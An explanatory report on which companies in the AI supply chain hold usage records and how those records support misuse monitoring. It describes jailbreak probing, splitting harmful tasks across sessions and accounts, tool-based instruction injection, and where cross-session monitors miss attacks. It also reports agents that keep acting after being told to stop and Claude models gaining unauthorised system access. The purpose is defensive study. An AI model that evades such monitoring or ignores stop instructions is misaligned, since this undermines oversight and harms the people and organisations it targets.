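# Access to AI usage data held by cloud platforms and other intermediaries for safety monitoring

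## Who develops, hosts and resells AI models, and what records each keeps

A business can buy access to a large AI model from the company that trained it or from another company. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and sells access to them directly, and Amazon also sells access through its cloud service, Amazon Bedrock. A software firm can buy from either one and build Claude into a product for insurers or law offices, whose staff may then use Claude every day without their employer dealing with Anthropic. Every company in this chain handles the questions and answers, or some trace of them, and can keep records. How much of this information reaches the company that trained the model matters for safety as well as for business, because a company that cannot see how people use its model will struggle to notice when someone uses it to do harm.

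The developer is the company that trains a model. The host, which may be the developer or a cloud company, runs the model on its servers and receives each request. Application builders put a model inside a product, and routers forward requests from one account to many models and hosts. Any of these companies is an intermediary when it stands between the developer and the end user.

A cloud company that hosts a developer's models can also be its investor and supplier. Amazon hosts Claude for its own customers, invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips and cloud infrastructure. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake at roughly $74 billion on paper and reported that Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over the next decade to Amazon's chips and cloud infrastructure. A developer in that position negotiates over usage records with a company it depends on for computing power.

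*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do if a model turns out to be dangerous after release: block particular users, cap the rate of use, remove features, forbid some uses, or shut the model down. All of these measures depend on the developer, or someone upstream, still controlling access and monitoring use. The paper advises developers to take particular care when partners have access to the model's weights (its trained parameters). It leaves open-source models out of its framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

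### One request, from the employee to the model and back

Suppose a software firm buys access to Claude through Bedrock and builds an assistant on it. A claims handler at an insurer gives the assistant a claim file and asks whether the policy covers the damage. The insurer and the firm are invented, but real services create the kinds of records described below.

The application receives the question first, along with the file and the handler's login. The software firm knows more about the request than anyone who handles it later, including who is asking, for which employer, and what that person asked last week. It can store all of this for as long as its contract with the insurer allows, and its engineers may be able to read it.

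Next, the application assembles a request from what the handler typed, the software firm's own instructions to the model, and the earlier turns of the conversation. Anthropic tells programmers that their applications have to send the full history each time, because its interface is stateless by default. The host therefore receives a good deal of context with every request, but usually not the handler's identity, because the request is sent under the software firm's account.

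A builder can restore some of that information by sending an identifier for each user. In *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, OpenAI asks builders on its platform to attach a string unique to each user, and to hash the username or email address first (run it through a one-way scrambling function). OpenAI can then tell users apart without learning who they are. It recommends these identifiers but does not require them. OpenRouter, a router that sells access to many models through one account, never forwards the raw identifier, only a hashed identity. If the builder supplies no identifier, all its users share a single identity upstream, and a block that one user provokes can affect the whole account.

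The request now reaches the host, in this case AWS, Amazon's cloud division. A sample log entry in AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* shows that a host can record the time, the account number, the region, the model, the role under which the calling software ran, the full text of the request and the answer, and the number of tokens (the units of text, often a word or part of one, by which hosts bill) in each. AWS fills in every field except some optional tags, so the metadata identifies the claims handler only if the software firm adds that information.

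This log is off by default. If the customer (here the software firm, not the insurer) turns it on, AWS writes it to storage in the customer's own account. The log covers only calls that pass through one of Bedrock's two endpoints. Separately, AWS may keep content itself to detect abuse, depending on the model and the customer's settings. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does not currently share that content with the model's developer.

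Anthropic is not involved when its model answers a prompt on AWS. AWS copies a developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot access, so the developer sees neither the prompts nor the logs.

The answer goes back the way the request came. In Anthropic's format, it includes the text, the token counts and, if the model refused, a policy category. The software firm can store this too. The handler reads the answer and approves or rejects the claim. If the answer was wrong and a family doesn't get the money it is owed, none of these logs will record that.

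If the software firm had bought directly from a developer, that developer would have taken AWS's place, but it would not necessarily have kept any records. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and responses. Anthropic has described its default in two ways. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* said that the company deletes inputs and outputs sent through its programming interface within 30 days, unless it has agreed otherwise with the customer or needs them longer to enforce its policies or comply with the law. In December, Anthropic's *API and data retention* said that conversation content is not retained by default, except for "Covered Models", which the company considers capable enough to need 30 days of retention. These were the Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models from version 5 on. Customers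 who wanted a guarantee that nothing would be stored still had to request a separate arrangement, so a customer without one should not assume that its content is deleted immediately.

### Content, metadata and safety signals

The records in this chain are of three kinds, and they differ a great deal in how much they give away.

Content is the prompts and outputs themselves, such as the claim file, the handler's question and the answer about the policy. Metadata are facts about a request other than its content. The metadata in AWS's sample entry show that an account called Claude Sonnet 4 at noon, sent 25 tokens and got 150 back, but not the topic. A safety signal is a short automated finding that leaves the content out. It comes from a classifier, an automated system that labels content by type of harm. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a design in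 which the company receives an alert's category and severity but no customer content. For the insurer, that might be "fraud, low severity".

Companies draw the line between metadata and safety signals in different places. OpenAI describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content. Under that usage, an offer to share "only metadata" could mean sharing a token count or a judgement that a certain account has been asking about nerve agents, so the term's meaning is worth checking in each contract that uses it.

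Unlike the other two, a safety signal also depends on somebody running a classifier over the content. A developer that receives only signals therefore relies on whoever chose the classifier, set its threshold and kept it working.

### Zero data retention, and why storing is not training

Many business customers want the host to keep nothing. Under an arrangement called zero data retention (ZDR), the host discards the content once it has processed the request. Anthropic says it does not store prompts or responses "at rest" (in lasting storage) after returning the answer.

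Zero data retention (ZDR) still allows some monitoring and storage. The host must process content to respond to it, and OpenAI runs automated safety checks on each interaction even for ZDR customers. But the host can't go back later and examine many interactions together, which is the main reason safety teams want stored content. ZDR covers only content, so a host can still keep account and usage data. Some content is also exempt. OpenAI retains images that it flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report, and Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its safety systems flag a session. Some features also require storage. Anthropic's batch service, which takes large jobs and returns the results later, holds data for 29 days, and ZDR does not apply to that data.

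Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* notes that the industry has no single definition of zero data retention (ZDR). Google customers, for instance, have to configure particular features carefully to get zero retention, because a feature that grounds answers in Google Maps can keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to offer versions of ZDR in which the customer stores the content and automated safety systems can still scan it. Anthropic now calls the older kind "Legacy ZDR".

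ZDR binds only the company that grants it. The software firm in the example could have a ZDR agreement with its host and still keep every conversation on its own servers. The firm would then hold the only complete record of what the claims handlers did, and would have part of the duty to review it. OpenAI, for example, makes customers who turn on ZDR responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

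Hosts may retain content for safety monitoring without training new models on it, though people often confuse the two practices. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data that business customers send through its API unless they opt in, but by default it keeps that data in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic likewise commits to never training on retained data without express permission. Customers therefore cannot infer from a no-training promise that their data will be deleted, or from a retention requirement alone that it will be used for training.

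Business Standard reports that Anthropic's staff cannot by default read the conversations the company retains for Covered Models. They can gain access through a controlled process after an automated system flags something, and the company records each instance. Under one OpenAI setting, the company retains content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

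### The main deployment configurations

Who holds the records depends mostly on who hosts the model and who built the application. The standard scheme comes from *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), which notes that one company can fill one or several roles in the chain. The table takes its configurations from that paper, along with most of its examples, which date from 2024. The last column adds what each arrangement means for the developer.

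| Configuration | Example | Who receives the content | Where this leaves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts the model and runs the application | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Receives everything the user enters |
| Developer hosts; another company builds the application | Duolingo Max, on GPT-4 | Duolingo, then OpenAI | Receives the requests, but under the builder's account |
| A cloud hosts the developer's model; another company builds the application | Mistral Large on Microsoft Azure | The builder, then the cloud | Depends on what the cloud agrees to pass on |
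| A cloud hosts an open-weight model | Llama 2 on a cloud service | The builder, then the cloud | Receives nothing unless a contract provides for it |
| A builder runs an open-weight model on rented servers | A firm renting from AWS or Google Cloud | The builder, which is now the host | Receives nothing, and may not know that the application exists |
| Someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware | A private individual | That person | Receives nothing |

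An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Stein and colleagues noted that a company usually still hosts the model and so receives the usage data. The last row is the only one where the hosts are so many and so small that nobody could collect much data from them.

By 2026, customers could no longer tell from the brand on the invoice which row applied. Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles content on the customer's behalf, for Claude Platform on AWS, but Amazon is the processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud sells Claude in both forms, labelled "Anthropic managed" and "Google managed". In Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic is the processor even though one of the two versions on offer runs on Microsoft's Azure servers, so the company responsible for the data can be different from the one that owns the machines. Different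 companies may therefore hold the records of the same question sent to the same model through the same cloud company.

### What monitoring is meant to find out

In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) divided the information that usage records can provide into three categories, with a question for each.

Integration and usage information covers who uses AI, including which application builders have adopted a model, in which industries and countries, and how heavily. Metadata can provide much of this, and Stein and colleagues name hosts as the usual source in a later list of data points that governments could request. Application usage information covers how people use AI, for example whether an application screens job candidates or offers therapy, and how far the model can act through tools such as a web browser. It usually requires content or something derived from content, and usually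 comes from the application builder. The third category, impact and incident information, covers the resulting harm. It includes misuse statistics such as refused requests and closed accounts, which a host could compile from its safety signals, but for most of this category Stein and colleagues recommend observing what happens in the world. The insurer's wrongly rejected claim, for example, would appear in a complaint or court case long before it appeared in a log.

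A company that only develops the model is not the usual source for any of the three. A developer gets this information by also hosting the model or building the application, or by having someone else pass it on. This pattern has limits, because the list was drawn up with governments in mind and "usually" allows for exceptions. Hosts also receive the content that builders receive, but Stein and colleagues say hosts are constrained because users and builders often expect privacy from them. The pattern still fits the claims handler's request, which passed through a software firm and a cloud company and never reached Anthropic.

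Which of these records a developer can obtain, in what form, and with whose permission depends on the arrangement. The developer might receive whole conversations, monthly totals or a one-line alert. It might need permission from the end user, the builder, the host or a legislature, and sometimes from more than one of them. A developer may also be able to require that a record be kept without being able to read it. Anthropic, for example, requires 30 days of retention for Covered Models wherever they are offered, but on Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform the retained conversations stay inside the cloud company's environment.

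## Why safety monitoring needs records of many requests

Even under zero data retention (ZDR), a host can screen each request before discarding it. The argument for keeping records is that some misuse gets through this screening because no single request looks bad enough to stop.

### What a classifier can catch in one request

If someone asks outright for working malware, a classifier can detect the request from that message alone, so the host can refuse it without knowing who sent it or what came before.

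Applications often resend the earlier turns with each question, so a classifier can also detect a harmful project that develops over a long conversation, even when the host stores nothing. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that read one conversation at a time. It caught essentially every attack that stayed inside a single conversation, while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless sessions.

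To catch an AI agent that has been misled, a host needs to examine what the agent did as well as what the user typed. Agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts involving agents. In some, a user had divided a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, a compromised tool had given the agent a malicious instruction. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the divided tasks and 0.99 on the malicious instructions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Monitors that judged content scored 0.52 on the malicious instructions.

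### What shows only across requests, sessions and accounts

Some attacks rely on repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. A single refused prompt might be a student's clumsy question, but several hundred in an afternoon are hard to explain that way. If they all come from one account, the host can notice them just by counting that account's refusals. If they are spread across fifty accounts, the count on each stays low, and the host has to compare the prompts themselves to see that they are variations of one another.

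A harmful task is harder to spot when someone splits it into pieces that resemble ordinary work, because the pieces may not trigger any alarm. Each piece goes to a new session, a separate conversation or agent run that starts with no memory of the others. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* includes OpenAI's example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. The finished product may exist only on the attacker's computer, so the host has to reassemble it from pieces it had no reason to set aside.

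A program identifies its account by sending a secret string called an API key, so anyone who steals the key can use the account. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. They look odd only when compared with the owner's usual traffic. For example, an accounting firm's key might be used to summarise invoices for a year and then, one night, to write network software. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes such thefts as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

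An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Each later step may be harmless in itself but wrong because it goes against that instruction, which may have been given hours earlier or, if the agent has handed work to other agents, in a different session. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions agents that exploit software flaws to get into databases without permission. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

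### The operation against roughly fifty organisations

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, targeted roughly fifty organisations, including schools, retailers, energy companies, hospitals and government agencies. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and Anthropic identified two as undergraduates. They took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

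A lead agent routinely split the work among many agents running in parallel. The group saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so a new session could resume a campaign partway through. It also pursued several lines of work at once. In one, it used Claude to look for unknown flaws in network and security appliances and to test exploits on lab copies, which security companies also do for legitimate reasons. In another, it tried to break into the same kinds of appliance at government organisations. The research looks much worse when seen alongside the break-in attempts.

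Anthropic banned accounts associated with the group and added monitoring. In describing the case, it doesn't say how it first noticed the activity. In the same report, it credits a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner in a different case, a pro-Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic.

Help Net Security cites the operation against the fifty organisations while explaining why screening single requests is not enough. The harmful work was spread over many sessions and agents, but Anthropic does not say that single-request screening missed it, and such screening may well have flagged some of the intrusion work. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which it found through "a combination of automated safeguards and investigations". That figure does not show how many of the accounts were revealed by a single request.

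Records are also useful after an alarm, whatever its source, because without stored content an investigator can see what an account does next but has little way of finding out what it has already done. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an earlier operation against roughly 30 organisations, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and then investigated to find out how far it reached. Brown and colleagues cite this as a case in which Anthropic pieced the misuse together from separate sessions.

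### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a host runs a classifier on every request and counts the alarms on each account each week. An innocent account sets off an average of 2 false alarms a week. The alarms occur independently, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly $k$ alarms is $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}/k!$, where $\lambda$ is the average. The host flags any account that reaches 8 alarms in a week.

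An innocent account that averages 2 alarms per window reaches 8 alarms 0.11% of the time, which produces about 1,100 false flags per window for every million innocent accounts. If someone uses an account for harmful work that adds 12 alarms on average, the account's average rises to 14, and the host catches it 97% of the time.

Next, the same person spreads the work evenly over accounts at three hosts that share nothing with each other. Each host receives an average of 6 alarms, 2 false and 4 real, and has a 26% chance of counting 8 or more. The chance that all three miss the activity is 41% (0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74), so the chance that at least one catches it is only 59%.

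If the hosts join their records, they count 18 alarms on average. But they can't keep the old threshold of 8, because an innocent customer with three accounts now averages 6 false alarms and would reach 8 in about a quarter of all windows. Raising the threshold to 15 reduces that to 0.14% and catches the harmful work 79% of the time, which recovers about half of the detection lost to spreading. Recovering the rest is hard because the joined record includes false alarms from three accounts instead of one. A threshold of 14 would catch the harmful work 86% of the time and flag 0.36% of innocent customers, about as many as the three separate hosts would flag between them.

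Unlike the alarms in the example, real ones come in bursts, and a security company's legitimate work might set off dozens in a day. The example also gives every host the same classifier and assumes that the attacker doesn't know the threshold. It keeps the total at 12 after the attacker divides the work, although people divide work to make the parts look harmless. The example therefore probably overstates how well both the separate hosts and the joined system would detect the attacker.

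The example also assumes that the hosts know which three accounts belong together, but an attacker can open each one under a different name. Isak and Dressman (2026) made a similar assumption in *Magnet*. They tested a detector that follows a user across sessions, and all the activity in the test came from one user ID. They suggest that linking separate accounts would take information that is harder to vary, such as payment details, device fingerprints or internet addresses. A wrong link would add a stranger's false alarms to an innocent customer's total.

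Intermediaries can create the opposite problem by combining many users' requests. If an application builder sends the requests of 1,000 users through one account, that account averages 2,000 false alarms per window, and the total routinely varies by about 45 in either direction. Twelve more alarms would not stand out from that variation. The host could find them only if the builder attached a user identifier to each request.

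### Published detection and false-alarm rates

Neither Anthropic's announcement of its new monitoring nor OpenAI's preview gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The closest substitutes are two academic-style studies from 2026, both of which used simulated misuse.

Isak and Dressman compared detectors on 336 scenarios, a mixture of attacks split across sessions and other conversations. A detector that judged each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks, and 96.2% of its flags were right. Their detector, Magnet, keeps a list for each user of the harmful components that the model has supplied, such as a page for capturing passwords, and raises a flag when the list contains enough parts of a known attack. Magnet found 75.0% of the attacks, and about 95% of its flags were right, judging from its combined score. The study covered only two types of harm, and attacks were far more common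 in its balanced test set than in ordinary traffic. If the scenarios were split evenly between attacks and harmless cases, the published scores imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless cases. The same rate among a million innocent users would produce about 36,000 false flags.

Brown and colleagues took on the harder problem of work spread over separate accounts. Their system groups conversations by similarity, so it doesn't need to know who owns an account. When a group accumulates enough mildly suspicious material, a language model reads the relevant conversations together. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of the attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 55%. When set to catch 85% of the attacks, their system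 wrongly refused something in 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with about 9% for the single-conversation monitor.

The researchers also had six people attack the system for two months. To their surprise, it was good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same trick across sessions and accounts. This supports Anthropic's point about repeated probing. But the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large, and a commercial service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

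Grouping requests by similarity avoids the problem of identifying users, but it requires gathering request content, or data derived from it, from all the accounts in one place. A developer whose model runs on three clouds would need all three providers to contribute data.

### The evidence for and against 30 days

Both studies support looking across sessions or accounts, but neither establishes how many days of records a monitor needs. Anthropic's rule for Covered Models and OpenAI's default for abuse monitoring logs both use 30 days, but neither company has publicly explained how it arrived at that figure. Anthropic argues only that effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time". Help Net Security noted that Anthropic has not argued for 30 days in particular, or disclosed how long a stretch of traffic its automated systems analyse at once. Axios' *OpenAI previews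 zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it needs some context over time. The 30-day figure may have carried over from existing practice.

Anthropic's September report offers some support for having records that cover several weeks. Criminals used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, and a lone political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Thirty days of records would let an investigator reconstruct most or all of either campaign, whereas a week of records might have been enough only to notice that something was wrong.

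Other operations in the same report moved much faster. One intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and another attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. In such cases, how quickly someone examines the records matters more than how long the host keeps them.

The report also gives only limited support for the 30-day rule. The rule applies to the Fable and Mythos models, and only one case of misuse in the report, which involved copying a model's abilities, took place on them. The rule may still be necessary, because it makes a difference only for customers who would otherwise have ZDR, and misuse through ZDR accounts is the kind that Anthropic would be least likely to find and report.

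In the worked example, a longer window makes slow attacks easier to detect but fast ones harder. Someone who spreads the 12 extra alarms over three windows on one account has a 59% chance of being detected, the same as someone who spreads them over three hosts. Tripling the window and raising the threshold to 15 lifts that to 79%. But if the attacker does everything in one week, the longer window lowers the chance from 97% to 79%, because it adds two more weeks of false alarms. A host that has stored 30 days of records can run both tests, though this produces more false alarms, while a host that has stored seven days can run only the short one. This is a reasonable argument for storing more than the shortest useful window, but it would apply equally to 60 or 90 days, and each additional day leaves more confidential material in storage for someone to steal.

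Anthropic's own conduct is mixed evidence on whether monitoring needs retained records. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company acknowledged its retention policy would "pose real risks to our business success". Anthropic presumably believes in the policy if it expected to lose customers over it. Yet in September it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until its new monitoring system was ready, so it evidently thought it could do without some customers' records for a few months. Anthropic could test how long it needs to keep records by running its detectors on 7, 14 and 30 days of the same traffic and publishing how many confirmed cases each period reveals.

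### What metadata can show without content

Some misuse can be detected from metadata alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes what Anthropic calls the largest known attempt to copy Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts that it considered fraudulent. A host could notice this much traffic from request counts and account details without reading any prompts, though it would probably need more than counts to establish the purpose.

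In the same article, Anthropic accuses two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of passing their own customers' live conversations through Claude and using the answers as training data. The metadata from such traffic could look like that of any popular chatbot built on Claude.

Metadata can also reveal a stolen key if its use suddenly jumps, moves to a new country or shifts to the middle of the night. But an honest customer can produce the same pattern by launching a product or hiring a team abroad, and a careful thief can avoid it. The political hacker in Anthropic's report rotated among stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Token counts and timestamps also show almost nothing about a task that has been split up and run at an ordinary volume, or about an agent that ignores an instruction to stop.

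A host can do considerably more if it also keeps safety signals. The worked example needs only an account number, a time and a record of the classifier's alarm, all of which a host can keep after discarding the content. Magnet could in principle work similarly by reducing each session to a list of the harmful components it produced. However, somebody has to decide in advance what to look for. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that their detector finds only attacks whose parts an expert has already listed. When investigators learn of a new method, they can search stored conversations for earlier uses of it, but a log of old alarms will contain those uses only if the old classifier flagged them.

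## How intermediaries come to know more about use than developers do

Suppose the owner of a flat moves abroad and hires a letting agent. The agent meets the tenants, collects the rent and hears the neighbours' complaints, while the owner gets a monthly statement. If the statement mentions no problems, the owner can't tell whether nothing happened, the agent never looked, or the agent kept quiet about a problem to avoid losing a paying tenant. Economists call the owner a principal, meaning someone who relies on an agent to act for them, and call the difference in what the two know an information asymmetry. The owner can inspect the flat, pay the agent extra for reporting problems or write a duty to report into the contract. All of these cost money, and the tenants may object to the inspections.

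A developer whose model runs on another company's servers relies on that host to stop abuse, and learns about use mainly from what the host passes on. But the host also works for its own customers, who pay it to keep their business private, so the developer and these customers want opposite things from it.

### Why the gap persists

Part of the gap comes from who runs the servers. When developers let clouds run their models, the requests went to the clouds, and developers lost sight of them without anyone having to decide that they should. Developers gained sales in return. A 2025 staff report from the FTC, the US competition regulator, examined partnerships between three cloud companies and two developers. It found that developers wanted access to the clouds' business customers, and that at least one reportedly intended to prioritize the clouds' platforms over its own service. To narrow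 this part of the gap, the developer has to operate the service itself inside the cloud, or the host has to send back some information about use.

Customers also pay for confidentiality, which benefits both them and the host. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could study use through data that users volunteer, or through analysis that protects privacy. Volunteered data would be of little use against attackers, who won't volunteer. Hosts also compete with each other, so if one reports to developers and another doesn't, the second will attract both customers with trade secrets and customers with something to hide. The first will lose business without stopping much misuse. A rule that covered every host would remove that disadvantage, and methods that reveal less content would give honest customers less reason to object.

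Usage records are also commercially valuable because they show which industries are buying, what for, and where demand is growing. A host that builds its own models can use this information, and may not want to share it with a developer that could offer the same customers a direct contract. Developers have reason to be wary too. The FTC found that at least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. According to *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the partnerships also gave clouds access to information such as development methods and customer and revenue numbers, which they could use to build competing products. A contract could ease the mistrust by letting only a safety team use the records and by replacing customers' names with stable codes, but each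 side would still have to trust the other to keep its sales staff away from the data.

Keeping usage logs costs money and creates legal exposure. Storing a million tokens of English text, about four megabytes, costs far less than a cent a month, but guarding the text, reviewing it and answering lawyers' demands for it cost much more. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists logs among seven advantages that developers and deployers have over the other side in a dispute, and calls such records the primary source of information on how a system behaves in practice. A court can't order a company to hand over a log it never kept, so hosts and developers both benefit from keeping few records, at the expense of people with a claim against them. A developer may also prefer not to receive reports of abuse, because it would then have to explain any failure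 to act.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) calls such secrecy "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure". It points to the suspicious activity reports that US banks must file. The law protects banks from civil suits over reports made in good faith, keeps the reports confidential and penalises banks that fail to file. A similar rule for AI would need both the protection and the penalty, because protection alone would make reporting safer but give a host little reason to look for anything to report.

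Finally, most of the harm from misuse falls on people outside the chain. In the operation against roughly fifty organisations, the group took the phone numbers and home addresses of citizens who had no contract with Anthropic through which they could have required better monitoring. Suppose sharing records would cost a host and its customers $2 million a year, prevent $10 million of harm to strangers, and spare the developer $1 million in reputational damage. Sharing would leave society $9 million better off, but the developer would pay at most $1 million for it and the host would want at least $2 million, so they would not strike a deal. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Better information doesn't remove it, because the two companies could know all these figures and still not agree to share.

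Legal liability could change that calculation, depending on how the law assigns it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues for dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. If courts considered only knowledge, they would reward companies for avoiding learning how their services are used. Considering the capacity to prevent harm corrects for this, because a host that could have run a classifier would be held responsible for not running one.

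### What the developer knows and the host doesn't

Developers may know things that intermediaries don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests, and that much of this remains undisclosed. Developers also know what their classifiers look for and where those classifiers tend to fail.

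A host could learn some of this from public documents, but those documents often omit it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that only 4 of 13 companies tested their flagship model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. Only three published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. Developers have a good reason to withhold some of this information, because a precise account of what a classifier misses would help attackers. It might also help a host that sells a competing model.

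The host knows the customer's account, payments and traffic. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that the large cloud companies also sell storage, databases and login management, and may appear at several points in the same supply chain. A host might therefore know that an account sending odd prompts also rents a hundred servers. But the paper also found that AI services typically make few, if any, checks on customers' identities or intentions, so a host may have only a card number and an email address for a small customer.

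To see why neither company can judge a suspicious pattern well alone, suppose an account spends a weekend asking a model to find flaws in one brand of network appliance. Security companies do this for a living, and the group behind the fifty-organisation operation did it too. Assume that 1 in 100 accounts with this pattern belongs to an attacker. The developer's tests show that these particular prompts lead to exploits that work on live systems, which is 10 times as common among attackers as among honest researchers. The host sees that the account is a week old and pays with a prepaid card, which is 20 times as common among attackers. If the two clues are independent within each group, Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting odds by both figures:

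$$\frac{1}{99} \times 10 \times 20 = \frac{200}{99}$$

With only its own clue, the developer would estimate a 9% chance of an attacker, and the host would estimate 17%. Neither company is likely to close a paying customer's account on those odds. Combining the clues would raise the estimate to 67%, which would justify an urgent investigation.

Pooling can also clear an innocent customer. Suppose the host instead recognises a security company that has paid by invoice for five years, and that such a history is 20 times as common among honest researchers as among attackers. The chance that the customer is an attacker then drops to 0.5%. A developer acting alone might have cut off a firm that was doing legitimate security work.

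These figures are invented. Real clues overlap, so pooling them would usually help less than this. The developer's clue is also useless until someone applies it to the prompts. Either the host sends the prompts to the developer, or the developer gives the host its classifier and guidance on what the results mean. The second option keeps customers' content with the host, but the developer won't learn that its classifier has started to miss things unless the host reports what it finds.

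### Research on accountability in AI supply chains

The wider scholarship is mostly about who should answer for harm, but it repeatedly raises the question of who could have known. Cobbe and colleagues start from the old problem of many hands, where many people contribute to an outcome and it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. They argue that in AI the contributors are now separate organisations, each of which controls its own component and may have a limited understanding of companies one or two steps away. They call this limit on what a company can see the accountability horizon.

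A developer can't see past this horizon just by listing its partners, because the chain can change from one request to the next. In the researchers' example, a service that detects a face in a video sends the image to a second service to identify the person, and the result may trigger a third. The full list of companies involved may be clear only afterwards.

*Position is Power* (2025) describes the same problem with system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's words. Each organisation in the chain can add instructions, and each sees only the ones it added. The host's servers process the combined text because the model needs all of it, but the host's staff may never look at it. If a model behaves strangely inside one application, the model's developer may be unable to tell whether the cause is the training or an instruction that a reseller added.

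Better sharing between companies would solve only part of this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why knowledge of risks doesn't pass down a supply chain to the company that uses the system. Suppliers keep it to themselves, probably to protect commercial secrets. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from a combination of components and appear only once someone uses the system. In the last two cases, no supplier has a warning to pass on, so somebody has to monitor the system in use.

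Research on AI services can also give the developer a minor role. *From Models to Services* (2026), for example, centres on a "provider" that owns or licenses the model and runs it. If the provider only licenses the model, the paper treats the company that trained it as an upstream supplier, and therefore as an indirect participant.

Outsiders have difficulty finding out even who supplies whom. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched the web for news about 36 companies that provide large models. They collected more than 13,000 documents and used a language model to extract the relationships described in them, which involved about 9,700 organisations. One entry records that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. The researchers checked 50 entries by hand and found that 45 were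 correct in every field they examined and one had the wrong status. They could not check the sources for the other four.

The map has the most links around the large model companies, and Cen and colleagues acknowledge that it omits private deals. Contracts on usage records are often private, so the map shows which companies do business with each other but rarely what customer information they share.

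### How little companies disclose about use

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic measure of what developers publish. Researchers launched it in October 2023, when ten companies averaged 37 points out of 100. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Companies withdrew some information, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the criteria also changed. Wan and colleagues carried over only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, so the size of the drop doesn't mean much.

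Companies were especially secretive about what happens after release:

| Topic | Average score | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | 25% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Impact | 29% | 29% | 14% | 29% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% | 57% | 71% | 43% | 57% |
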